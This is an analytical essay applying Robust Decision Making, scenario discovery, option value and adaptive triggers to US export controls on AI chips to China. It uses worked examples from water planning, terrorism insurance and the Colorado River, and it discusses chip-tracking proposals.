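*Robust Decision Making* (RDM) applies the same test to hundreds or thousands of futures, using a computer model to work out how each policy does in each one. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes this as running the analysis backward. Analysts start with a policy and look for the futures in which it fails, whereas they would usually start with a forecast and look for the best policy for it. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as managing uncertainty through the choice of action, without relying on science to remove all of it first.

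A water plan from southern California shows the steps. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier, planned to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. It made no allowance for climate change. RAND began testing the plan with the agency in 2007:

1. Analysts and managers framed the decision. They listed six uncertain factors, the actions the agency could take and a measure of success, and the analysts built a model connecting them. The plan failed if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, came out at least 20% above the agency's best estimate.
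2. The analysts ran the plan to 2030 in 200 different futures. It failed in 120 of them.
3. They looked for what the failures had in common and found three conditions: rainfall fell by 10% or more, the share of rain soaking into the aquifers fell by 3% or more, and climate change hurt imported supplies more than expected. The plan was in serious trouble only if all three happened together.
4. They revised the plan. If the agency checked supply against demand every five years and acted when the gap grew too large, the failures fell to about 30.
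5. They set out the trade-offs. Adding every improvement they had considered would remove almost all the failures but would be the hardest to carry out. The agency chose the regular checks along with more recycling and more storage for dry years, which left 25 failures.

RAND calls the third step *scenario discovery*. Analysts often do this with an algorithm called PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method. Each run of the model is a point in a box with one dimension for each uncertain factor. PRIM repeatedly trims a thin slice off one side of the box, each time picking the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining points. It is "patient" because each slice is thin, so one bad cut does little harm.

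Analysts judge the final box by its *density* (the share of runs inside it that fail) and its *coverage* (the share of all failures that fall inside it). Trimming the box further usually raises density but lowers coverage. A good box has high density and high coverage, and is simple enough to describe in a sentence, as with the three conditions in California.

### Terrorism insurance and the Colorado River

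The water plan's results depended mostly on the weather, while those of chip controls depend more on what people do, as did the outcomes in a RAND study of terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with a federal guarantee that would compensate insurers for very large losses, as long as they offered cover against attacks of all sizes. When the programme came up for renewal in 2007, legislators wanted to know whether it would cost or save taxpayers money.

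RAND ran its model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice those of 2001, and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured owners. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the programme would be expensive, but both had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing. RAND found that at almost any other level of compensation, the programme saved taxpayers money. Congress renewed the programme, and Lempert and colleagues say the study played a significant part in the debate, though they are assessing RAND's own work.

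The two agencies' forecasts had depended on an assumption about politics that few people would have defended. Forecasts used in chip policy could easily depend on a similar one. A forecast of H200 revenue, for example, needs an assumption about how many of the permitted chips Beijing will let companies buy.

The Interior Department's Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the large dams on the Colorado River, has recently used these methods on a much bigger scale. (RAND's Groves, Fischbach and colleagues had applied RDM to the river for a 2012 study.) The current operating rules expire in 2026, and nobody knows how dry the river will become. The bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains that analysts combined 400 possible patterns of river flow with three starting reservoir levels to get 1,200 futures running from 2027 to 2060.

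One test was whether Lake Powell would stay above 3,500 feet in every month. Glen Canyon Dam, which holds back the lake, stops producing electricity ten feet below that level. In the draft results in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Resources (Affected Environment)* (2026), the two most robust plans passed in 87% and 82% of futures. Two others passed in about 25%, and taking no action passed in 20%. The results again depended on how strict the test was. When a plan had to keep the lake above 3,500 feet in only 60% of months, some of the weaker plans passed in as many as 80% of futures, although the two leaders stayed ahead.

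The analysts also looked for the conditions under which each plan failed. One of the weaker plans would probably let the lake fall below 3,500 feet if the flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a ten-year drought. The worst ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. Anyone can make that comparison without knowing the odds of another drought. Analysts of chip policy have only four years of broad controls to compare with, and the rules changed several times in that period.

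RDM can show which plans protect a reservoir, but the scores did not settle the decision, because keeping more water in the reservoirs means delivering less to users, and the seven states on the river could not agree on long-term rules. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), published in July, therefore added a preferred option, a ten-year framework within which officials would write detailed rules later. In August, the Interior Secretary signed the decision, with operating guidelines only for 2027 and 2028, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026).

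### An outline study of chip controls

Nobody appears to have published an RDM study of chip controls. The nearest equivalent is a workshop reported in Institut Montaigne's *Semiconductors European Views on Four 2029 Tech Transfer Regime Scenarios*. In April 2025, 13 compliance and export-control specialists from ten European chip companies and research organisations rated four possible systems of technology controls for how achievable, effective and desirable they were. The ratings are useful evidence of what European industry wants, but they were the participants' own judgements, and no model was used to test each system in many futures.

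An RDM study could use the following factors. The ranges are illustrative, though some draw loosely on the published estimates of smuggling and Chinese production.

| Uncertain factor | Illustrative range |
|---|---|
| Year in which AI can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 to 2040 |
| Share of its chip needs that China could meet by itself in 2030 | 10% to 90% |
| Share of the denied chips that smugglers replace | 0% to 40% |
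| Share of permitted American chips that Beijing lets companies buy | 10% to 100% |
| Delay to Chinese AI from having a fifth of America's compute | 3 to 24 months |
| Cut in American chip research for every $10 billion of lost sales | $0 to $3 billion |

ICLE puts the first two factors at the centre of the debate. The second needs a wide range partly because past forecasts of it were poor. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers are using older lithography machines to increase production far faster than American policymakers had expected. Varying the last factor tests the claim in ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) that sales to China give American chipmakers more revenue to invest.

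The study would test Deny, Cap and Sell on three measures. A policy might pass if the United States had at least five times China's compute in 2030, if Chinese models were at least six months behind when AI could replace the best researchers, and if American firms lost no more than $20 billion of sales a year. With five values for each of the six factors, there are 15,625 futures, or 46,875 runs for the three policies. Analysts could run everything twice, once with a model in which strict controls speed up Chinese chipmaking and once with a model in which they don't, because specialists also disagree about whether they do. The computing would be easy, but it would be much harder to write a model that both sides accept as a fair test.

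A version with two factors is small enough to work out by hand. It extends the earlier toy model, in which the rival wants 100 units of compute and could meet a share *b* of its needs by itself if completely cut off. Let *e* be the share of the denied chips that smugglers replace. Under Cap, Washington sells 50 units, and Chinese factories replace only half as large a share of what is still missing because their protected market is smaller. The rival's compute is then

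- Deny: 100 − 100(1 − *e*)(1 − *b*)
- Cap: 100 − 50(1 − *e*)(1 − *b*/2)
- Sell: 100

Combining five values of *b* (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%) with five values of *e* (0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%) gives 25 futures. If success means holding the rival to at most 60 units, Deny succeeds in 13 futures, Cap in 3 and Sell in none.

Deny's 12 failures illustrate how scenario discovery works. The box in which *b* is at least 50% contains 15 futures, including all 12 failures, so its density is 80% and its coverage is 100%. Narrowing the box to futures in which *b* is at least 70% leaves 10, all of them failures, which raises the density to 100% but lowers the coverage to 83%. A box based on smuggling is much worse. Of the 10 futures in which *e* is at least 30%, only six are failures, so the density is 60% and the coverage is 50%. On these numbers, a government that wants to make Deny more robust should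 try to keep *b* low, perhaps through controls on chipmaking equipment, before it spends more on catching smugglers.

If officials also want American firms to keep at least a third of their possible sales to China, Deny fails in all 25 futures. Cap is the only policy that passes both tests in any future, and it does so in just three.

### Eight worlds and a base case

Sullivan and Feldman (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026) offer a simpler way to test policies against different futures, using a grid of eight possible worlds. They directly discuss export controls only in the four worlds where China is racing.

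| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | Advice on export controls, or the nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Tighten them as far as they can be enforced, at every layer of the chip supply chain and together with allies |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | None given; protect compute, model weights and key staff, and keep China from buying the intellectual property of failed AI companies |
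| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Chip controls are almost useless if China has its own chips; otherwise they can still buy time |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | None given; spread American systems abroad and perhaps use a brief lead to block others |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Keep them to slow China, without getting in the way of American sales elsewhere |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | None given; welcome partners but keep critical parts of the technology at home |
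| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | They bring less benefit and could even hurt American efforts to spread AI abroad |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | None given; compete to make American and allied systems the standard |

The advice for world 3 depends on why catching up is easy, so an official who hears that China is catching up needs to find out whether it is making good chips or copying American models.

The lack of advice for the other four worlds is a weakness, because chips last for years and China can change its mind. In world 2, Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reaches superintelligence. China could then use any chips the United States had already sold it. Someone who thinks we are in world 2 therefore still has a reason to limit sales.

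Officials who use the grid start from their base case, the world they think most likely, and hedge against the most dangerous alternatives. They ask which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong. Sullivan and Feldman want the National Security Council to test policies this way and to keep a plan ready for each world.

Robust Decision Making has no base case, which helps when opinions about the most likely world change quickly, as they did in 2026. An official who accepted Brookings' view in February that AI progress had levelled off would have started from worlds 5 to 8, but by November the evidence on AI research pointed towards worlds 1 to 4. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns against basing plans on comfortable futures that merely seem probable, and adds that preparing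 for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work well in easier ones. That is probably true of better intelligence or stronger computer security, but less true of a chip ban, which gives up 55 points in future 4, where the United States has least to fear.

The grid also has no model, so it can't show how much a control helps or at what point it stops helping. "Hard to catch up" could mean a lag of eight months or eight years. But a minister can work through eight worlds in an afternoon and question every step, while few ministers could find a mistake in 46,875 model runs. The two methods would work well together because the grid can supply factors that a model might omit, such as China's strategy, and analysts can then use a model to find the values at which the advice changes.

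### Whether counting futures smuggles in probabilities

In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad first worry that robust satisficing depends on the probabilities it is supposed to avoid. Preferring a policy because it passes in more futures gives each future the same weight, which looks a lot like assuming that all the futures are equally likely. Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues acknowledged this in 1972 when they proposed an early measure of robustness. They noted that their measure gives the same answer as assuming equal odds and scoring acceptable outcomes as 1 and all others as 0.

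The chip-sales table has the same problem. At a threshold of 40, Deny passes in futures 1 and 3, while Cap and Sell each pass in futures 2, 3 and 4. If an analyst splits future 1 into three versions, with fast progress arriving in 2027, 2028 or 2029, Deny passes in four of the six futures and Cap and Sell each pass in three. The split makes Deny look the most robust, although the analyst has learned nothing new.

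The range analysts choose for a factor can also change which policy is more robust. In the two-factor model, suppose success means holding the rival to 75 units instead of 60. Cap then passes in 18 of the 25 futures and Deny in 17. If analysts drop the futures in which China meets 90% of its own needs, because they think that could never happen, the two policies tie at 17 out of 20. If they also drop the futures at 70%, Deny passes in all 15 that remain and Cap in 14. Officials who disagree about how well China can replace American chips would disagree about which range to use, and so about which policy is more robust.

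One reply applies when analysts count probability estimates instead of futures, as some RDM studies do. Suppose officials accept any probability of future 1 between 10% and 60%, split the remaining probability equally among the other futures, and want an expected payoff of at least 45. Cap meets this target in half of the range, Sell in 45% of it and Deny in none of it. Leonard Savage objected to putting probabilities on probabilities because they average out to a single figure, here 35%. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that the evidence may justify only a vague opinion. In that case, no estimate in the range is the correct one, and the share of the range in which a policy meets the target is not a probability.

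They aren't sure how persuasive this reply is. RDM researchers often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct probabilities exist. The reply also fails when analysts count futures, as they usually do, because exactly one future will happen.

The Bureau of Reclamation uses its scores to rank plans by how well they hold up across a wide range of conditions, and doesn't present the scores as probabilities of success. This is sensible, but the ranking can still depend on the mix of futures, to a degree that varies from case to case. The leading Colorado plan failed the Lake Powell test in only 13% of futures, so it would rank below a plan that passed in 24% only if most of the weight were on that 13%. The order of the top two plans, which passed in 87% and 82% of futures, is much less secure.

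The weights don't matter when one policy passes in every future where another does, and in at least one more, because the first policy is then at least as robust under any weighting. In the chip-sales table, this rule settles every comparison except at thresholds above 35 and up to 40, where Deny passes in future 1 but fails in futures 2 and 4. The hidden probabilities therefore distort the comparisons in this example less than the choice of threshold does.

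Scenario discovery is another way to avoid the problem, because its main result describes when a policy fails. The finding "Deny fails if China can meet 70% of its own needs" doesn't depend on how many such futures an analyst included, as long as there were some. Officials must still judge how likely China is to reach that level, but they have one specific question to investigate. RDM's developers also say that the method "does not determine the best strategy" and is meant to show the main trade-offs. If they keep to that, most of the objection no longer applies, but they can't also claim that robustness tells a government what to choose.

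### Why settle for good enough

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a government should count the futures in which a policy is acceptable rather than those in which it is best. They compare the possible estimates of the odds to voters. In the 1960s, the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed a rule that resembles an ordinary election, in which each voter picks one favourite. Robust satisficing is closer to *approval voting*, in which voters may support every candidate they find acceptable.

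Under Starr's rule, similar policies can split the vote, as similar candidates can in an election. As the probability of future 1 runs from 10% to 60%, Sell is best over 39% of the range, Cap over 37% and Deny over 24%, so Sell wins. If the government instead considers two versions of Sell that differ only in paperwork, and each is slightly better in half of the cases where Sell was best, they get about 19% each and Cap wins. This can't happen under robust satisficing with a fixed threshold, because whether a policy is acceptable doesn't depend on the other options.

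This protection from added options disappears if "acceptable" means having low regret, as it usually does in RDM studies. With a limit of 25 points of regret, Cap passes in all four futures, and Deny and Sell each pass in three. If an official adds the emergency option from the discussion of minimax regret, Cap fails in future 1 and only ties with Sell, even though its payoffs haven't changed. RDM's developers prefer regret because officials want choices that won't look foolish afterwards beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters more that extra options can't change the result.

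They also argue for a fixed threshold because a catastrophe is terrible even if nobody could have prevented it. If a war over Taiwan scored −50 under every policy, every policy would pass a test based on regret but fail one based on a fixed threshold. The fixed threshold seems right for a government that wants to know how exposed it is, although the result wouldn't help it choose among those policies.

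The comparison with voting doesn't prove that robust satisficing is the best rule. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that other voting systems, including some that need no threshold, might do better. They also note that there is little evidence on whether RDM leads to better decisions in the long run, because the method is only about 25 years old and the policies it informs take decades to have their full effect. Chip controls could provide a quicker test, since some of their effects show up within a year or two.

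Running a model more times cannot test a policy against a future that nobody included. RDM researchers try to reduce the risk of missing an important future by asking people who disagree to suggest futures and by searching for combinations of factors that make the favoured plan fail. But they can vary only the factors in the model. If a study of the H200 had assumed that Chinese companies would buy every chip the US government allowed, even a million runs would not have included a future in which hundreds of thousands of those chips sat in Hong Kong warehouses.

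## Waiting, reversibility and rules that adjust

The rules covered so far treat the choice of policy as final, but governments can change course, as the US government did with the H20. A policy that scores lower today can be the better first choice if it leaves officials more options later, when they know more.

### What an open choice is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a government that must decide whether to develop a piece of wild land. Building now would destroy the wild land for good, but if the government waits, it can still build once it knows how much people value the land. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a ring road through the public forests around Paris. Planners who replace uncertain values with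 their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not risk-averse. The OECD gives three conditions for option value: the future must be uncertain, at least one choice must be irreversible, and the decision-maker must expect to learn something by waiting.

Chip sales can meet all three. Suppose the four futures in the decision table are equally likely. The government picks a policy, later learns which future it is in, and can then switch. Let *w* be the share of the total value that falls before the government learns this. If a policy's effects are spread evenly over ten years and the government learns which future it is in after two, *w* is 0.2.

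Suppose also that chips sold in future 1 do damage that nobody can undo, so the payoff there stays at 0 whatever the government does next. A government that sells first averages 50 points before it learns the truth and 51.25 afterwards (the average of 0, 50, 65 and 90). One that denies first averages only 40 beforehand, but can then choose the best policy in every future, for an average of 61.25. The totals are

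- Sell first: 50*w* + 51.25(1 − *w*) = 51.25 − 1.25*w*
- Deny first: 40*w* + 61.25(1 − *w*) = 61.25 − 21.25*w*

Denying first is better whenever *w* is below one half, even though Deny has the lowest expected value of the three policies if the government can't change its policy later.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that option value is a value of information that depends on keeping the choice open. In the chip example, learning the truth adds 11.25(1 − *w*) points for a government that denied first, but only 1.25(1 − *w*) for one that sold first and can no longer repair future 1. The difference is 10(1 − *w*). *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) adds this kind of correction to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Denying first is better when the correction is larger than 10*w*,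 the average payoff the government gives up by not selling immediately.

The example assumes that *w* is the same in every future, but *w* should be higher if AI progress is fast, because more of what matters then happens early. If *w* is 0.8 in the two fast futures and 0.2 in the two slow ones, denying first scores 54.75 and selling first scores 51, whereas they tie at about 50.6 if *w* is 0.5 throughout. Denying first does better because it protects the government during the early years of future 1, and in the slow futures it gives up sales for only a short time.

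The prospect of learning more can favour a more cautious first step. Economists have established this irreversibility effect most firmly for all-or-nothing choices. It doesn't always hold when a government can adjust the amount it sells, although *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than people generally recognise.

### Which side is irreversible

Denial can also do permanent damage. Suppose that if Washington withholds chips in future 4, American firms lose the Chinese market for good and the payoff stays at 35. The score for denying first is then 47.5 − 7.5*w*, which is lower than the score for selling first at every value of *w*. Changing only the assumption about which losses are permanent makes the option-value argument favor selling.

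Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes the same conflict in pollution policy. Pollution may do lasting damage, which is a reason to act early. But a power station can't get its money back after it installs filters, which is a reason to wait. In Pindyck's basic model the cost of the policy is entirely sunk, and uncertainty multiplies the level of harm that justifies acting by

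γ ÷ (γ − 1)

Here γ is a number above 1 that falls as the harm becomes harder to predict. If the interest rate is 4% and the harm has no trend but fluctuates by 20% a year, γ is 2, so the harm must be twice as large as an ordinary calculation would require. With fluctuations of 10% a year, it must be about 1.4 times as large. Permanent costs would similarly raise the threshold for a chip ban. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein argues that regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing irreversible harm later, but warns that sometimes every choice risks such harm.

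Selling older chips (Cap) seems to avoid the dilemma. If Cap has no permanent effects, it scores 61.25 − 12.5*w*, which is higher than denying first for any *w* above zero and higher than selling first until *w* reaches 0.89. The result changes if Cap does have permanent effects.

| First move | Permanent effects | Score | If *w* = 0.2 | If *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | None | 61.25 − 21.25*w* | 57 | 48.5 |
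| Deny | 35 in future 4 | 47.5 − 7.5*w* | 46 | 43 |
| Cap | None | 61.25 − 12.5*w* | 58.75 | 53.75 |
| Cap | 20 in future 1 | 56.25 − 7.5*w* | 54.75 | 51.75 |
| Cap | 20 in future 1 and 65 in future 4 | 50 − 1.25*w* | 49.75 | 49.25 |
| Sell | 0 in future 1 | 51.25 − 1.25*w* | 51 | 50.5 |

A cap whose results are permanent in both futures is always slightly worse than selling freely. So before officials can use option value to defend any of the three policies, they need to know whether chips and markets can be recovered.

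Washington can't take back a chip once it has been exported, and chips last for years. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) points out that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that arrived before the rules tightened in 2023. The weights of a trained model outlast even the chips. But the military and commercial advantage from exported chips shrinks as better ones appear. Exported chips therefore behave much like pollution in Pindyck's model, where it is a stock that builds up with emissions and decays at a steady rate. If the compute added worldwide each year keeps growing 2.5 times a year, a shipment equal to 10% of this year's additions will equal only 1.6% of the additions two years from now. Selling chips is therefore close to irreversible if the next two years are decisive, but much less so if the outcome depends on the next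 ten.

*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, as saying that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) puts its share at 34% in the first half of 2026, when it shipped 678,000 AI chips to China, 44% fewer than a year earlier. The decline is steep, but Nvidia has not lost the market completely. Chinese buyers have also ordered millions of its weaker cards and pay high prices for H200 servers. The main obstacle to further sales seems to be Beijing's policy, which could change.

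Fisher and Hanemann treat irreversible damage as an extreme case of slow recovery. They describe lakes that stay full of algae long after the pollution stops, and trout that never return because another species has taken their place. Huawei could similarly replace Nvidia if programmers get used to Huawei's software. But a partial recovery by American firms might be enough to justify denial. With *w* at 0.2, denying first is still better than selling first if those firms could later regain at least 25 of the 55 points lost to denial in future 4.

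The H200 policy has so far kept neither choice fully open, whether to withhold chips from China or to keep selling to it. Washington can't recall the chips that reached Chinese companies, and the sales did little to keep Nvidia's place in the market because Beijing held back most of the purchases. A cap on sales keeps both choices open only if the seller can disable the chips later or their effects fade quickly, and only if China buys enough of them to stay interested in American technology.

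On this evidence, the harm from selling is harder to reverse in the next year or two than the harm from restricting sales. Over a decade, the market losses caused by restrictions may be harder to reverse. This supports starting with restrictions if the recent forecasts of very fast progress are roughly right, but not keeping the same restrictions indefinitely.

### Signposts, triggers and prepared next steps

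Fisher and Hanemann distinguish three ways of planning. A government can fix all its decisions at the start. It can revise its policy when new information arrives, but write each version as if no more were coming. Or it can plan from the start how it will respond to what it learns. American chip controls have mostly followed the second pattern. In 2023, for example, BIS promised to watch for growth among Chinese suppliers and adjust, but it did not say how much growth would change the rules.

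*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways*, a method that grew out of Dutch water planning, is an example of the third. It works roughly as follows:

1. Planners define what success means.
2. They find the conditions under which the current policy would stop succeeding, called its *tipping point*.
3. They list other policies, find the tipping point of each, and note which policies would rule out others later.
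4. They choose a first step and prepare the next ones in advance.
5. They watch chosen indicators, called *signposts*, and take the next step when one of them reaches a set value, called a *trigger*.

A plan for a sea dike might require builders to raise it once the sea has risen by an average of 10 millimetres a year for ten years, so planners don't have to predict when that will happen. The same kind of rule would help with chip controls, because forecasts of AI progress changed several times in 2026. If officials know that a cap stops working once China can meet 70% of its own chip needs, a new forecast changes only the date when they expect to drop the cap.

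A government that started with Cap could prepare for both directions. The values below are only illustrative.

| Trigger | Prepared next step | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testers find that AI progress at leading American developers has doubled in speed again within a year | Stop licensing older chips to China | A developer could hide the evidence, or exaggerate it to keep chips from Chinese competitors |
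| The United States has less than eight times China's compute | Pause sales until it has more than ten times as much | Chinese companies could conceal data centres or rent more chips abroad |
| Huawei's yearly output, using only Chinese memory, reaches 10% of Nvidia's in computing power | Allow American firms to sell chips of the same quality | Huawei could pass off smuggled memory as Chinese, and American sellers could promote high estimates of its output |
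| A leading model proves to have been trained entirely on Chinese chips | Relax controls on finished chips but keep those on equipment | A developer could do the hardest training on smuggled chips and deny it |
| Exporters can't locate 5% of the advanced chips sent to a country | Require licences or tracking for that country | Smugglers could use another country, or return chips to a warehouse for an inspection |

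The best protection against gaming is evidence that the interested party doesn't control. For Huawei's output, that means teardowns of chips bought on the open market rather than company announcements. Combining signposts also helps, since each one is incomplete. A dike planner who watches only the average sea level may miss a change in storms. Similarly, how far Chinese models lag doesn't show which chips trained them.

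A trigger must also leave enough time for the next step to work. Washington can stop new exports within days, but that does nothing about the chips already delivered, so a trigger for tightening has to fire well before the danger point. A trigger for loosening can wait for stronger evidence, because the government can approve the sales a few months later at modest cost. (This reverses if a few months are enough to lose the market.)

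Officials also have to decide whether to publish the triggers. Publishing them lets companies plan and shows Beijing what it would gain by changing its behaviour. But Chinese buyers who see the compute ratio approaching 8 to 1 will hurry to stockpile chips before sales stop. Tightening in small steps would reduce this rush, since buyers would gain less by buying before each step.

### Thresholds that move

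The performance thresholds in the chip rules work much like triggers, since crossing one changes how a chip is treated. The 2023 threshold is fixed at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Exporters can tell exactly which chips reach it, but its significance changes each year as both American and Chinese chips improve.

One alternative is to let the line follow the American frontier. Phillips-Robins and Tan trace this idea to the period before 2022, when the United States generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead. The Biden administration instead sought as large a lead as possible. The Trump administration has returned to the earlier approach, reportedly planning to sell chips about 18 months behind the best. If the speed of Nvidia's chips doubles every 1.43 years, an 18-month-old chip is about half as fast as the newest one. The line would also rise about fourfold in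 three years even if Chinese chipmakers made no progress, so China would receive American improvements after a delay.

Phillips-Robins and Tan would instead set the limit at the performance of China's best widely available chip and raise it as that chip improves. American firms could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers anything much better than they could buy at home. They calculate that the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. A limit that matched the 910C would allow a TPP of about 12,000, which would exclude the H200. Tying the limit to Chinese chips would also make catching up less rewarding for Huawei, because each improvement would allow American firms to sell an equally good chip in China.

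They exclude prototypes so that Huawei can't raise the line by building a handful of very fast chips. But Huawei has more recently moved to smaller dies, and its newest chip does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, for a TPP of roughly 7,900. If officials set the line by the newest chip instead of the fastest, it would drop by a third even though Chinese chipmaking had not got worse. A rule of this kind would need to specify which Chinese chip counts and include memory as well as TPP.

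Limiting the quality of chips that can be exported doesn't limit how many are sold. In April 2026, Phillips-Robins and Tan estimated that the American lead over China in total compute was between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and that the H200 rule could permit up to 2 million sales. Suppose China had 2.8 million H100-equivalents and the United States had ten times as many. Selling China 2 million H200s would reduce the lead to less than 6 to 1, if nothing else changed. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest aiming for 8 or 9 to 1, which on the same assumptions would allow roughly 300,000 to 700,000 chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to allow sales only while the lead is at least 10 to 1.

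Nobody can measure the ratio precisely. In 2025 the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips that year, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Phillips-Robins and Tan criticise Moolenaar's proposal for a yearly estimate by the intelligence agencies, because one wrong estimate would mean wrongly approving or blocking a whole year of orders.

As a rough calculation, suppose American compute is known exactly and estimates of Chinese compute have errors as large as ChinaTalk's range implies. If the true lead were 12 to 1, Moolenaar's rule would stop sales by mistake about 27% of the time. If it were 8 to 1, the rule would wrongly allow them about 23% of the time. Halving the typical error would reduce these figures to about 11% and 7%. Stopping sales at one ratio and resuming them only at a higher one, as in the table of triggers, would also prevent small errors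 from switching sales on and off every year.

Even if the ratio is measured perfectly, holding it constant lets Chinese compute double when American compute doubles. That may be acceptable to someone who cares about the relative lead, but not to someone who fears that China will reach some absolute amount, such as enough to run a dangerous model on a large scale.

### Sales that buy information

*Conditional controls* make restrictions depend on safeguards. Officials consider a chip's speed and its buyer, but also whether it has features that make smuggling easy to detect. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed adding such a condition to the exception that let small buyers import 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. In countries with a high risk of smuggling, the limit would fall to 200 chips per company but stay at 1,700 for chips with approved security features. A smuggler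 who wanted 50,000 unprotected chips would then need 250 shell companies instead of 30.

Burga's idea was designed for the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced and formally repealed in November 2026, but it could also apply to licences for Malaysia or Brazil. There is a precedent in a 2016 exemption that let companies send sensitive data abroad without a licence if they encrypted it to a high standard. American cloud providers now advertise that they meet that standard.

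The most practical feature is location verification. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message, the chip sends back a signed answer, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance *d* from the server can't exceed

*d* = *ct* ÷ 2

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time for the round trip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. Someone could cheat by extracting the chip's secret key and answering from another machine in Singapore, but would have to do this for every smuggled chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

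A smuggler can more easily disconnect the chips, but officials can still learn from which chips go silent. Suppose 5% of the chips in a country have been smuggled out, and 95% of those go silent, compared with 2% of the rest. An inspector who checked only silent chips would find that about 71% were smuggled, compared with 5% if the inspector checked chips at random. But if honest owners kept 20% of their chips offline, for security or other reasons, only 20% of the silent chips would be smuggled. Location checks therefore work best when few honest owners keep their chips offline.

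The main benefit of tracking chips' locations may be better knowledge of the overall scale of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but estimates vary widely. Counting missing chips would replace much of the guesswork about how many cases go undetected. But location data can't show who is using a chip over a network, so the amount of compute China uses remotely would remain as uncertain as before.

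Congress has been considering a requirement of this kind, the Chip Security Act, since May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether chips have gone somewhere forbidden. The department could choose location signals or "periodic" inspections. Rehman objects that owners could move the evidence before a predictable visit, and adds that nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at short notice.

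The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In December the House included the bill in its annual defence legislation, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

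A chip that Washington could switch off remotely would make the sale itself reversible. In one design, a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed unless it receives a renewed licence. In the two-period example, where a cap otherwise does lasting harm in future 1, this would raise the cap's score by 5(1 − *w*) points, or 4 points if *w* is 0.2. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says remote disablement still needs research, and expects many governments to reject chips that a foreign power can turn off. Burga advises against relying on any such feature for sales to China, because a determined state might defeat it. For now, location checks can help keep chips in permitted countries, but they don't make it safe to sell to a forbidden one.

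### When rules change too often

Rules that adjust make it harder for companies and allies to plan. Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* describes the confusion after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, said that existing trade carried on much as usual. New projects were harder, because a company that chose a country for a data centre couldn't know whether Washington would later cut off its chips. Some companies held back, while others hurried to build before the rules changed again, and Southeast Asia attracted more than $55 billion of investment in 2025.

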